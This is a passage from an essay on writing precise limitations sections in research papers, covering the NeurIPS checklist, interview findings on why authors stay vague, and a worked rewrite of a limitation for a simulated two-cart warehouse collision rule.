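There is little evidence so far that the worksheet improves what authors write. Four researchers tried a near-final version on their own unpublished papers, and all four agreed in a survey that they felt better prepared to write about the papers' limitations. They came from the developers' institutions or were close collaborators, and the survey measured their confidence, not whether readers understood the results better.

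NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, can influence authors more because it rejects papers without its checklist. In the first item of the 2026 version, authors state whether the claims in their abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidelines, these claims should also reflect how far authors can expect the results to generalise. By that standard, Jin and colleagues would have to remove the reference to reality from their abstract or test their shield on a real robot.

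In the second item, on limitations, NeurIPS asks authors to identify strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice and explain the implications. A good answer would often include a direction of error, although NeurIPS doesn't explicitly ask for one. It doesn't ask for a next test either. Authors answer each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and one or two sentences of justification, so someone who has only listed ideas for future work could still answer "yes".

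### Why authors stay vague

The best evidence about authors' reasons comes from interviews by Smith and colleagues. More than half of the participants raised the concern that admitting limitations would make rejection more likely. One thought reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and tried to disclose only a few. Another usually included three or four, partly to avoid admitting too much.

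Some participants also felt pressure to make their results sound general. One said that reviewers value generalisable work more, so researchers want to overemphasise how far their results generalise "even if it isn't necessarily true". This may be a particular problem for grid studies, because most readers care about grids only for what they might show about something else. An author who limits every claim to a 10 by 10 grid may worry that nobody will want to read the paper.

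These interviews show only what some researchers believe about reviewers' behavior. Smith and colleagues recruited most participants through social media, and note that the volunteers may have been more open to discussing limitations than most researchers are. They call for more research on how reviewers respond to openness. Researchers could test this by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in the limitations section, and comparing their scores.

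Conference organisers have tried to remove the fear that reviewers will penalise honesty about limitations. NeurIPS states in its checklist that it will instruct reviewers not to do this, and it tells reviewers that authors should generally "be rewarded rather than punished" for being open. The instructions alone are not evidence that reviewers follow them.

Participants also gave lack of space as a reason. NeurIPS allows nine pages for the main text, so a paragraph about limitations leaves less room for results. Authors can put details in an appendix, which has no page limit, but reviewers may not read it. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for conferences on language processing, requires a section titled "Limitations" and doesn't count it towards the page limit, which is eight for long papers and four for short ones.

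Lack of space probably doesn't fully explain why limitations are vague, because a vague sentence can be as long as a precise one. Hill and colleagues write that scaling to larger teams "presents a complex challenge". They could have used the same space to say whether they expect the advantage of plan messages to grow or shrink with more agents. If space were the main cause, limitations should be more specific where they don't count toward the page limit. Comparing similar papers from the two venues would roughly test this, although the fields also differ in other ways.

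Authors may also lack the experience to recognise which limitations matter. Junior researchers reported more difficulty than senior ones, partly because they had few published examples to learn from. Advisers had told two of them that they listed too many limitations. Some participants didn't know which limitations to put first, and one described researchers who kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity.

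A better reason for caution is that authors may not know which way a missing feature would change the result. One of Smith and colleagues' participants objected to speculative warnings in general, pointing to health advice that people followed for decades before anyone tested it. Later authors could likewise repeat a guess from a limitations section as though it were a finding. Smith and colleagues advise authors to report what they know first, then clearly label any speculation.

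Sometimes the precise way to state a limit is to say that the direction of its effect is unknown. In Barfuss and Mann's model, a little noise in both agents' observations lowered their rewards, but more noise could make cooperation stable. A researcher who had tested only perfect observation could reasonably write that noise might help or harm, and explain why. That is more useful than writing that future work should consider noise, because the next experimenter would know to test several levels of it.

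### A vague limitation rewritten

Suppose the authors of the two-cart experiment claim that their waiting rule prevents collisions, and end their paper with this invented limitation:

> Our experiments use a simplified grid world. Future work will extend the approach to more realistic settings.

Both sentences may be true, but neither would help a warehouse engineer decide whether to use the rule. A precise version could read:

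> In our grid model, carts A and B never collide. The proof assumes that B always knows whether A is one cell short of the crossing, that B stops as soon as it decides to wait, and that no other cart uses A's lane. The second assumption is the most likely to cause collisions in practice. At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², B needs 2 m to stop, so it will stop in A's path if both carts are due to enter the crossing together. We expect the grid to underestimate collisions at this speed. The next test should add braking and a delay of 0.25 s, and change nothing else. Under the current rule, we predict a collision every time both carts are due to enter the crossing together, but none if B decides 3.5 m from the middle of the crossing and brakes whenever the carts' distances from the middle differ by less than 2 m.

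The authors can justify putting braking first by comparing the expected damage. At 2 m/s, slow braking causes a collision every time the carts are due to enter together, while the 10% sensor miss rate from the earlier example would cause one in about a tenth of those approaches if B had no memory. The effect of a third cart depends on how busy the lanes are. This ranking needs only the speed, the braking rate and the miss rate, so it is a simple version of the severity scale that researchers have asked for.

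Unlike the vague version, this one makes a prediction that a test could prove wrong, for one speed and one braking rate. If the carts didn't collide, the authors would know that they had misunderstood either the braking or the timing.

A second claim from the same experiment would need its own statement. Suppose the authors also report that giving B a memory made no difference. Braking is not the main concern there, because the result depends on B seeing the whole state. They could write:

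> Memory did not help because B could always see A. We expect memory to reduce collisions if B's sensor misses A at random, but not if a shelf hides A during both looks. The next test should compare B with and without memory in both cases.

The abstract needs a change too, since many people will read nothing else. "Our rule prevents collisions between warehouse carts" could become "Our rule prevents collisions between two simulated carts that see each other and stop instantly". An engineer whose carts need 2 m to stop would then know that the guarantee doesn't cover them.
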